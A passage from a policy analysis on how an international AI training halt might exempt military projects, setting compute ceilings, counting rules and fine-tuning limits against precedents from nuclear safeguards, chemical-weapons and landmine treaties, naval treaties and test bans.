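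No state has yet completed such an arrangement. Australia, which is acquiring eight nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact with Britain and the United States, was still negotiating one in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement from its mission to the UN in Vienna. IAEA inspectors have visited sites connected with the programme and taken environmental samples. Australia has also committed not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or produce nuclear fuel as part of the programme (EU, 2026), although paragraph 14 does not require this. Forgoing those activities would make it much harder for Australia to use the exemption to build a bomb.

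Brazil plans to make its own fuel from low-enriched uranium. Its equivalent provision is Article 13 of an agreement with Argentina, the two countries' joint inspection agency and the IAEA. Talks began in May 2022. By September 2024 inspectors had tested a way to check the design of a land-based prototype reactor without exposing secrets, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Brazil (2026) told a review conference of the treaty in May 2026 that it was regularly consulting both agencies, but did not announce an agreement. The first submarine is now due in 2038, thirteen years late, so there is little hurry, as Petrov (2026) reported in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*. In September South Korea formally asked to begin its own talks, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

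Governments also disagree about who decides. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on November 18, 2026, China's ambassador argued that the board and all member states should settle how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has authority to negotiate such arrangements (Alaska Native News, *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, 2026). The IAEA's reports do not resolve the question. In Brazil's case, the agency's director general will send the finished arrangement to the board "for appropriate action", which could mean a vote or only a discussion.

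Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, objects to the provision itself because, he says, exempting naval fuel means safeguards no longer apply equally to everyone. In a statement published by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission, the AUKUS partners answer that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and provided for it. Both points can be true. The drafters did provide for it, but they left nearly all the details to later negotiations.

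An AI halt should not do the same. Brazil's talks have lasted more than four years. With *g* = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls 81-fold in four years, so a model that once took 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.2 × 10^23. That is below the threshold, so the ministry would no longer need the exemption it had been negotiating. Few armed forces would agree to wait that long, and the others would press for permission to start training during the talks. Once they had it, they would have a strong incentive to prolong the talks. Submarine fuel avoids this problem because it stays under normal safeguards until an arrangement exists. A halt should likewise forbid a military run until the annex lists it, and the parties should agree on the first entries before signing.

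Paragraph 14 also depends on inspectors being able to measure the uranium fuel that comes back from a submarine and compare it with what went in. This check would not work for an AI model, because its parameters, also called its weights, are a computer file. A defence ministry could return one copy and keep another, and no measurement of the returned file would reveal the second copy.

### Contractors and shared clouds

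Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies lead AI development and that defence contractors have formed partnerships with several of them. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much control a supplier can retain. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

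A ministry that holds this view will want to control its models but may still need a company to train them. If a contractor's run can never be exempt, the clause favours states whose armed forces train models in their own institutes over states that buy from industry. The United States buys heavily from industry and would probably refuse such a clause. If every contractor's run is exempt, a developer can exempt its whole training programme by signing one defence contract.

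A workable middle course is to exempt individual runs. The state would list a contractor's run in the annex before it starts, and only the ministry would be allowed to use the resulting model. The whole run would count against the state's allowance, however little of it the ministry paid for. The company in the example would then have to choose between training the model for the ministry and giving up the shipping firms, or keeping it as a commercial project, which the halt forbids.

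An exemption by site is hard to apply to shared cloud data centres. A cloud provider can switch a chip from one customer to another within minutes, so the same machine might run a military job in the morning and train a retailer's model in the afternoon. Listing the whole data centre would also exempt the retailer's training. The parties could instead list a separate group of machines, with its own network and locked doors, and treat the rest of the building as civilian.

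Armed forces may also rent chips abroad. Unless the clause says who must report such a run, the host state and the customer's state can each leave the reporting to the other. The simplest rule is for the host state to report the run and for the run to count against the allowance of the customer's state.

### Transfer back to civilian use

Copying a model out of an exempt programme is easy. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 200 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. A ban on transfer therefore has to cover copies, fine-tuned versions and any civilian model trained on the exempt model's outputs. If the ban left out models trained on outputs, a company could use distillation to recover much of the exempt model's ability without copying the file.

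The ban should not cover every output. If a military model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, the hospitals should get the repair, which does not help anyone train a model. A sensible clause would let the results of military work circulate but forbid developers from using them as training data. Inspectors would find that hard to enforce, since text and code carry no reliable mark of their origin.

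Training methods are harder to contain than models. If an exempt team finds a way to train with half the compute and tells its civilian colleagues, a civilian run of 10^24 FLOP can then achieve what used to take 2 × 10^24. The method may fit on one page, and engineers who change jobs take it with them. Secrecy orders and separate staff would slow the spread, but other states could not easily confirm that the separation was real.

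The better answer is to limit what the exemption permits. A clause could exempt a listed military project from the training limit but keep it under research restrictions like those in the MIRI draft. The army would then be allowed to train its model with known methods but not to look for better ones, just as Australia will run reactors without making fuel.

### What stricter rules would cost the armed forces

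A closed list of sites and projects would reduce secrecy and delay new projects. The armed forces would have to disclose that a project exists, and sometimes where it is. Large data centres would lose less secrecy, because satellites can already see their buildings and power lines. The delay is a bigger problem. Requiring every party's consent to add a project would let a rival block it in a crisis, but the list would not be closed without some consent requirement. The 1991 settlement suggests a compromise, in which a state may add a project on short notice if it removes others that use at least as much compute. The state would keep control of its own priorities without enlarging the exemption.

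A ban on civilian use of exempt chips would be fairly cheap. If the army needs one run of 10^25 FLOP a year, it will use about 2.8 million chip-hours annually, on the assumptions used for the 10,000-chip state. If it rented 10,000 H100s from a cloud provider at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, it would finish each run in under twelve days and pay about $7 million, or $28 million over four years. It could instead buy 1,000 chips for about $31 million, plus electricity, buildings and staff. Buying costs only a little more than renting, and the army can use the chips to operate its existing models between runs. The main drawback is that each run would take nearly four months, and an army that suddenly needed a new model could not borrow ten times as many chips from civilian customers.

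A ban on transferring weights would triple the ministry's costs. In the example it paid only a third of the bill because the company expected to earn the rest from shipping firms, and without those sales the ministry would have to pay all of it. It would also stop receiving reports of faults from thousands of commercial users. The ban would strain alliances too. If "out" means out of the listed project, an army could not give its planning model to an ally fighting beside it. If allies may receive the model, it could also leak from them, so each ally would have to accept the same restrictions. Paragraph 14 already requires a state to tell the IAEA about any export of exempt nuclear material, and a halt could require the same for models.

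## Setting a ceiling on military training compute

Once the parties agree which projects count as military, they can set a numerical ceiling on how much training those projects may do. Over the past century states have agreed on such ceilings for warships, nuclear tests and poison gas, and some worked much better than others. The MIRI draft is the closest thing to a template for AI. It defines most of the units and counting rules that a military ceiling would need, though it sets no separate ceiling for armed forces.

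### What to cap

A clause could cap the FLOP in a single run, the FLOP in all runs over a year, or the number of chips the armed forces own. These limits have very different effects on the 10,000-chip state, whose chips manage about 10^19 operations a second at 8-bit precision. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run still allows it some 300 runs a year. A yearly ceiling of 10^25 FLOP is much tighter, because the chips get through that in

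10^25 / 10^19 = 10^6 seconds,

or just under twelve days. For the other 97% of the year they could only run finished models.

Under a yearly ceiling alone, the state could use its whole allowance on one run of 10^25 FLOP. If *g* is 10, that run would match the old frontier about a year sooner than runs of 10^24 FLOP would. A clause can prevent this by limiting both the compute per run and the total per year.

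One H100 can perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so roughly 320 of them would use up a yearly allowance of 10^25 FLOP. Limiting the armed forces to 320 H100s would restrict their training as much as the yearly ceiling does, but it would also greatly lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to produce a prohibited model after it stops complying. In the table, that model is assumed to need a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods available at signature.

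| Limit | Most training in a year (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 per run | 3 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 19 months |
| 10^25 per year | 10^25 | 10^25 | 19 months |
| Both of these | 10^25 | 10^24 | 19 months |
| 320 chips | 10^25 | 10^25 | 50 years |

Scher and colleagues also worry about breakout, and would let the council that governs their agreement limit the total production of AI chips. Armed forces would resist a cap as low as 320 chips, because they need chips to run the models they already have. Exempting those chips would remove most of the cap's benefit, since most of them can also train models.

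Some proposals cap the speed of a cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites typical figures of 10^20 operations a second for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations a second is the speed of 100,000 H100s, so that limit would not affect the state with 10,000 chips. The paper also considers memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but finds both too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

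Nuclear testing shows the weakness of a limit on single events. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep every underground weapon test at or below 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT) from March 31, 1976. They did not limit the number of tests, and they carried out several hundred more. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for numerical caps and think it at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads. The effect seems to have been modest, since in 1983 the United States began to deploy the B83, a bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, eight times the limit. Designers could test a device at reduced yield and calculate how the full-strength version would behave.

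AI developers work in a similar way, training small models and extrapolating to large ones. A compute limit on single training runs would stop a defence laboratory from building the large model, but the laboratory could still learn how to build it from smaller runs. A limit on total compute per year would also restrict that learning.

### How high to set it

The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and it requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. Because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run, Scher and colleagues put the main limit a little below the scale of near-frontier models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24. The post-training limit is aimed at large modifications to models that predate the agreement, since published weights can't be recalled. By mid-2025, developers had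 trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many.

The rules for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may matter more to a defence ministry than the ban on larger runs. Before a run in this range starts, the state must report it and give the agreement's technical body access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve it in writing. The spare-parts model, at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, falls in this range, so the US and Chinese armies would each need written approval from the other country's inspector before training such a model on their own repair logs.

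This suggests a small concession. The parties could keep the military ceiling at 10^24, the same as for civilians, and exempt the ministry only from showing a rival's inspectors the data for listed military runs. The ministry would keep its secrets, but its runs could be no larger than civilian ones. Other parties would still need some way to confirm the size of those runs.

The draft also lets the technical body authorise particular runs above 10^24 if its director-general judges the activity safe, though either the United States or China can veto an authorisation. The draft's examples include self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An army could apply to train a model that drives its supply trucks, but a general-purpose planning model would be a poor candidate.

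A ministry might still insist on a ceiling of 10^25. It could present this as 2023 technology because, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, GPT-4 was the first model to pass that mark and about 30 had done so by 2025. But training methods have improved since GPT-4. Even if *g* had been only 3 since then, a run of 10^25 today would be equivalent to one of more than 2 × 10^26 with GPT-4's methods.

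#### One tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bases its ceiling on what defence requires. An army needs small amounts of nerve agent to test masks, detectors and antidotes. The convention therefore permits the chemicals on its Schedule 1, the most dangerous list, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. Protective purposes are those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons, according to the text reprinted by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

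Part VI of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the limits. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in any year. Even below these limits, it must be able to justify the types and quantities. Most production must take place at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the combined volume of all vessels above five litres may not exceed 500 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. States declare planned production at least 90 days before the year begins.

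Even if all 193 parties held a full tonne, the total would be about 0.3% of the 70,494 tonnes of chemical weapons in the main category that states declared and eliminated under the convention. The real amounts look far smaller. The OPCW (2025), which carries out the convention, reports that states withdrew only 2.9 tonnes from their weapons stocks for permitted purposes before the last declared stockpile was gone in 2023. At the end of 2024, 24 states had a total of 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities. Inspectors visited 11 of these facilities during the year. None of the year's 200 industry inspections recorded an "uncertainty", although 11 raised issues that needed further attention. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) lists 21 of the 24 states as having met the deadline for 2026.

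The serious evasion happened outside the declared facilities. Syria amended its original declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and activities involving six more warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised remained open, and they involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. The ceiling on permitted production had little to do with this, because Syria could have hidden part of its weapons programme under a total ban too.

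The annex has a rule on small quantities that is worth copying. It lets laboratories make up to 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it, but any production for defence, however small, must take place at a declared facility. A halt could likewise let civilians carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP without monitoring but deny this to the armed forces, because their small runs are the most likely to be tests for a large one.

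#### The minimum number of landmines

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 limits an exemption by need, without setting a number. Article 3 lets a state keep mines to train deminers and develop detection methods, up to "the minimum number absolutely necessary", and each state decides for itself how many that is. During the negotiations, most governments took the phrase to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands, but they left this out of the text.

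According to Landmine Monitor's June 2021 count, *Mines Retained*, 88 states initially kept 1,177,703 mines, an average of more than 13,000 each. By 2021 the total had fallen by 88%, to 143,160, which suggests that many of the first declarations were far above any real minimum. Seven states had never reported using any of their retained mines, including Nigeria, which had declared its stock in 2004.

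Progress since then has been uneven. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 23 states with more than 1,000 mines, down from 31 in 2021. Bangladesh still has the 12,050 mines it had in 2021 and used none in 2024, according to the Mine Ban Convention Meeting of the States Parties' *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties* (2025). Only 48% of the states that owed a report in 2025 had submitted one. Finland, the other state with more than 12,000 mines, was one of five European countries leaving the convention in 2025 because of the threat from Russia, according to UN News (2025).

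The mines Finland retained did little to help it return to mine warfare, since it had destroyed about a million others. A need test is more dangerous for compute. A defence ministry that sets its own "minimum necessary" has every reason to name the capacity it already owns, and if it later leaves the halt, it keeps all of its chips and exempt models. The formula used for chemical weapons, a fixed ceiling plus a duty to justify any amount below it, is clearly better.

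### Counting rules

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is of little use until the parties agree how to count operations. Numerical precision is the easiest part to settle. The MIRI draft closes the loophole in Miotti's 32-bit definition by counting the higher of a run's 16-bit equivalent and its number of operations in the developer's chosen format. A run of 10^24 operations at 8-bit precision counts as 10^24, even though its 16-bit equivalent is lower. The same number of operations at 32-bit precision would count as 2 × 10^24.

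Lower-precision operations therefore count in full toward the ceiling, so a laboratory with plenty of chips but a tight FLOP allowance would do best to train at 16 bits. The state with 10,000 chips would then take 23 days instead of 12 to use up a yearly allowance of 10^25 FLOP, which is little burden if its chips would otherwise be idle.

Utilisation is harder to verify, because chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, and an operator who wants to appear under the ceiling can claim that they waited longer than they did. The parties could avoid this dispute by counting every hour a chip takes part in training at its full rated speed, whatever speed it achieved. A run at 50% utilisation would then count as twice the compute it actually used, so ministries would ask for a higher ceiling in return. That would be a good trade, because inspectors can check which chips were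 assigned to a job more easily than how efficiently the job ran.

#### Repeated training and generated data

The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, but it has no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and later wants to double that. A second run of the same size would break the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, but ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP arguably would not.

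A better rule would count training compute by model. Each model's total would cover all the training that went into its parameters, including the training of every earlier version, and a new run would be legal only if it kept the total under the ceiling. If a developer merged several models, the merged model's total would be the sum of theirs. Models from before the halt already exceed any likely ceiling, so their count would start at zero on the day of signature and have a lower limit.

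A count based on parameters still misses the compute used to generate training data. Suppose a contractor uses an existing 100-billion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens of training data, then trains the 10-billion-parameter spare-parts model on them. Generating the data takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of inference, and the training takes 6 × 10^22. More than three quarters of the compute would go uncounted. The rule should include any inference whose output the developer uses for training. Enforcing this will be difficult, because generating training data looks just like ordinary use of a model.

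#### Runs split across sites

A developer can also divide one run among several data centres. The law can deal with this simply, by treating all computing that contributes to the same parameters as one run, wherever it happens and whoever owns the chips. Otherwise, members of an alliance could each train to their own ceiling and combine the results.

Enforcing a ceiling depends on knowing where the chips are. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a location, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a job together. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a single group that size would be of little use for evading the ceiling. But an army has more secure sites than almost any other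 organisation. It could reach 10^24 FLOP in a week with 16 chips at each of 100 bases, provided its engineers could make training work over slow connections. The draft restricts research into distributed training partly for this reason. It would be sensible to also require the armed forces to declare every AI chip, with no minimum cluster size.

### Understated warships and exempt classes

The naval treaties between the world wars combined a precise counting rule with almost no checking. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. These figures were in "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.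 The parties had to scrap dozens of ships named in the treaty. Each navy also had to tell the others the displacement and main dimensions of every new capital ship, but nobody had a right to inspect one.

Several navies understated the weight of their ships. Italy began the battleship *Littorio* in 1934 with a declared weight of 35,000 tons, but it weighed more than 40,000 when finished. Italy's cruiser *Gorizia* was about 17% over the 10,000-ton limit for its class, which the British discovered in 1936 when an explosion forced the ship into dock at Gibraltar. The United States listed its *Lexington*-class aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed. It left out about 3,000 tons more by stretching a clause that permitted extra weight for protection when old ships were rebuilt.

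These excesses were small compared with what the navies built outside the ceilings. The Washington treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but set no total for the class, and the five navies soon began several dozen cruisers at or near those limits. The London treaty of 1930 set totals for American, British and Japanese cruisers, with separate allowances for ships with guns above 6.1 inches and for the rest. Japan then built the *Mogami* class, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on a declared 8,500 tons. The ships actually weighed well over that, and after the treaties had lapsed Japan replaced the guns with 8-inch ones.

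The naval treaties also exempted small ships. The Washington treaty did not count ships of 10,000 tons or less as carriers, so Japan designed the *Ryujo* to stay under that limit. The London treaty extended the definition to carriers of any size but exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons. Japan put so many weapons on torpedo boats below that weight that one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934 and most of its crew died.

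The *Mogami* is the most useful warning for an AI ceiling because a state could similarly prepare for the end of the limit. It could train a set of specialised models, each under the limit, with a shared design that lets it combine them into one large model once the limit ends. Counting the compute used to train each model towards the combined model's total would make the combination illegal during the halt, but it would not lengthen the breakout time afterwards. Only the cap on total yearly training compute limits how much of this preparation a state can do.

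The United States and the Soviet Union also had to decide how to treat an exempt class when they limited nuclear weapon tests. Both had considered using nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and the Soviet Union had used them to dig reservoirs and put out gas-well fires. The 1974 treaty limiting weapon tests left such explosions to a later agreement. But a nuclear explosion used to dig a canal produces much the same data as a weapon test, so a higher limit for civil explosions would have made the weapons limit pointless. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 therefore limited each civil explosion to 150 kilotons, the same as a weapon test. It allowed a group of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could identify each one and measure its yield.

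A halt would also need to restrict non-military training above the military ceiling, because a defence ministry would otherwise move its runs to national laboratories, space agencies or medical projects. The MIRI draft's authorisations for activities deemed safe could allow this, so any run authorised above the military ceiling should produce only a narrow model with little use beyond its approved purpose.

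### Measuring against the ceiling

The 150-kiloton limit led to a dispute that lasted well over a decade. Neither side could put instruments beside the other's tests, so each estimated yields from distant earthquake detectors. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the shock than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An explosion of the same size therefore registered at least 0.3 magnitude units higher if it took place in Kazakhstan. Magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so an analyst who ignored a difference of 0.3 would overestimate the yield by a factor of

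10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 2.5.

A perfectly legal test of 150 kilotons would have looked like 375.

The Reagan administration reported in 1984 that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet record consistent with the limit. The treaty offered a partial remedy by requiring each side to hand over data on the geology of its test sites and on past explosions of known yield, which the other side could use to calibrate its instruments. But the exchange was due only when the treaty was ratified, and the US Senate did not approve it until 1990, partly because of doubts about verification.

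A joint experiment in 1988 helped end the deadlock. Each country measured a test at the other's site with a cable in a nearby hole. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed reveals the yield. New protocols in 1990 gave both sides the right to take on-site measurements of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December.

An AI halt could have the same problem. Inspectors barred from entering a military data centre would have to infer the size of a training run from its power draw, heat and network traffic, which also vary with the chip, the precision and the software. The parties should therefore do calibration runs before signing, so that calibration does not have to wait for ratification. Each party would carry out a run of known size on the kind of machine its armed forces use while the others took readings.

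Compute is easier to limit than a bomb's yield in one respect, because a computer can count operations and stop at a set number. Designers cannot predict yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI ceiling needs no such tolerance, and a run that exceeds it is very unlikely to be an accident.

### Who may lower the ceiling

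The parties would have to divide the ceiling by *g* each year to hold capability constant as methods improve. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the ceiling would fall as follows.

| Years after signature | Ceiling if *g* = 3 | Ceiling if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |

Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China can restore the old ceiling by withholding its vote, and a country with a large exempt programme would be tempted to do so. The full agreement comes up for review only every three years. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold with *g* = 3 and a thousandfold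 with *g* = 10.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for a faster procedure, but it is still not fast enough. States can change technical parts of the convention without a full amendment. If the OPCW's executive council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change counts as approved. States have used this procedure to loosen rules as well as to tighten them. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records a change to Part VI, effective October 31, 1999, that eased the notice requirement for shipping tiny medical samples of saxitoxin, a natural poison.

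The list of banned agents took longer to update. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. States approved adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019. The OPCW (2020) explained what states would have to declare, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Over 27 months, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about 12-fold if *g* = 3 and nearly 180-fold if *g* = 10.

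Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that meets regularly and can revise limits quickly. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. To set new limits, they would track how models score on a broad set of tests and lower the limit when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. They would add a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

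A military ceiling is difficult to set because outsiders cannot test the exempt models. The panel would have to rely on civilian models trained using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the MIRI draft lets the technical body evaluate. If a defence laboratory found a better method and kept it secret, the panel would set the ceiling too high.

The parties could reverse the default by having the ceiling fall every year on a schedule written into the agreement, unless they agreed by consensus to keep it where it was. A veto could then block a freeze but not a scheduled cut. Ministries would object less than one might expect, because algorithmic progress would let a run at next year's lower ceiling produce about as good a model as a run at this year's. The civilian threshold would have to fall in step, or companies would soon be allowed larger training runs than the military. Emergency powers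 to lower the ceiling faster would still be necessary because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the average rate. An emergency reduction should therefore stand until the council agrees to lift it.

### How compute differs from tonnes and ships

The historical ceilings were weakened much more by what they left out than by false figures. The overweight Italian ships exceeded their limits by about a sixth, while the lack of a limit on the total for cruisers let five navies build dozens of large warships. The test ban's 150-kiloton limit seems to have held, but weapons development continued below it. Negotiators of an AI ceiling should therefore worry less about measuring each run precisely and more about uncounted runs, generated data and undeclared chips.

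Compute lacks some of the features that made the older ceilings work. A tonne of sarin is no deadlier today than it was in 1997, so the chemical limit has never needed lowering. Armies also use up the agents they test with, whereas a trained model can be copied and used indefinitely. Past violations are also harder to verify. The British could establish the *Gorizia*'s weight years after its launch, and a seismologist can reanalyse an old recording of an explosion. Inspectors can count a finished model's parameters but can't tell from the model how long the developer trained it, so they have to rely on records kept during the run. Battleships took years to build in yards that anyone could watch, but the 10,000-chip state can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, too quickly for most governments to respond.

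A falling ceiling also eventually becomes too low to enforce in practice. Once it reaches 10^22 FLOP, 16 chips can exceed it in little more than a week, and inspectors cannot realistically find every group of 16 chips in a large country. A ceiling that starts at 10^25 FLOP falls to that level in three years if *g* is 10 and in about six if *g* is 3. One that starts at 10^24 FLOP takes two years if *g* is 10 and about four if *g* is 3.

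Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run and 10^25 per year, falling on schedule, the state with 10,000 chips could use about 3% of its capacity for training in the first year and less each year after. Leakage from declared chips would be small as long as the count was reliable. To keep it reliable for more than a few years, the parties would have to slow improvements in methods, which is another reason to keep exempt laboratories under the research restrictions.

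## Exempting only deployment and fine-tuning

A clause could let armed forces run existing models and adapt them to military work, without letting them train large new ones. This would be a large concession under Miotti's draft, but the MIRI draft already lets everyone run old models and fine-tune them with up to 10^23 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the exemption would matter only if it raised that limit or excused armed forces from showing their training data to a rival's inspectors.

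### What armed forces would gain and lose

Militaries can use existing models for translation, summaries of intelligence reports, programming and much of the staff work behind a plan. Engineers can also improve a model's results without changing its parameters, by writing better instructions or connecting it to other software, and the MIRI draft does not count such methods as training. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to changes during a war, such as an enemy's new vehicle or a new jamming pattern. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the MIRI limit.

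The armed forces could not expect a better general-purpose model. They would also have trouble where no existing model is worth adapting. A navy that wanted to train a large model on sonar recordings would have to stay within the halt's ordinary limit for new models. An army that distrusted its model, perhaps because a foreign company had trained it, could not train a trustworthy replacement of the same size.

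The exemption favours whichever country is ahead at signature. The United States could choose among its companies' best models, while most countries would have to build on models whose weights are public. The clause also needs a list of existing models that closes before signature. Otherwise, every party would have a reason to finish as many large training runs as it could during negotiations.

### How much a model can gain after its first training

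Ivanov estimates that, for open-weight models, about half of recent progress would continue if pretraining stopped improving. Allowing fine-tuning without a limit is therefore a large concession.

Reinforcement learning accounts for some of the largest gains. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to raise the score of its V3 base model from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. It later reported that the full series of runs leading from V3 to R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the total for V3. If the chips did as much arithmetic per hour as they had for V3, the runs used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If they ran at full rated speed, the total was about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Both estimates exceed the MIRI limit, though not by a wide margin, so the limit would have stopped the project.

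Developers have since used far more compute. xAI indicated in July 2025 that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had taken about as much compute as pretraining. If outside estimates of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the whole model are right, the reinforcement learning took about 2,500 times the MIRI limit of 10^23 FLOP. A defence laboratory held to that limit could match the result only with more efficient methods. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, this would take about 3.4 years.

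Distillation takes much less compute. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions that a Google model had written. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or roughly 10^19 FLOP, and raised the model's score on the same examination from 27% to 50%. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on another 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47% with reinforcement learning and 72.6% with fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

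No workable limit on fine-tuning compute would stop distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another, but the imitator is seldom better overall than the original. An army could use distillation to put the skills of the best listed model into one small enough to run in a vehicle, and other parties could probably tolerate that. Reinforcement learning is a bigger worry because the model learns from its own successes and doesn't need a better model to copy.

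Longer reasoning at run time changes no parameters, so a limit on training does not affect it. Muennighoff and colleagues gained another seven points by making their model continue past the point where it would have stopped. DeepSeek raised its score from 71.0% to 86.7% by taking the most common of 64 answers to each question. Assuming 10,000 tokens per answer, 64 answers to one question take about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed can perform in less than a minute. Voting works when answers are easy to compare, as in a mathematics contest, and would help less with a campaign plan. A laboratory can also keep the correct answers and fine-tune on them, which is one more reason to count inference that produces training data.

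Models in deployment can also help researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. That assessment now looks outdated, since OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI may soon help to improve training algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running automatic classifiers over all of a model's inputs and outputs to catch forbidden research. Companies could fairly easily add AI research to the filters they already use, but they would find it hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the filters cover all use. This would be even harder for an army, because its prompts may include its war plans.

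### Two places to draw the line

The MIRI draft uses a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP to separate fine-tuning from new training. It counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a laboratory cannot avoid the limit by calling that work new training.

The European Commission set a relative threshold for a different purpose, which was to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one under the AI Act. Its July 2025 guidelines put the threshold at one third of the original training compute. A company whose modification uses more than that may continue, but it has more paperwork to do because the Act requires providers to document their models.

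| Model being modified | Original training (FLOP) | MIRI limit | One third of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts model | 6 × 10^22 | 10^23 | 2 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Frontier model of 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

The relative threshold is strict for small models but extremely loose for large ones. The state with 10,000 chips could spend more than six months modifying a frontier model without crossing it. When a company cannot find out how much compute it took to train the original model, the Commission sets the threshold for the most capable class of models at a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is still 33 times the MIRI limit.

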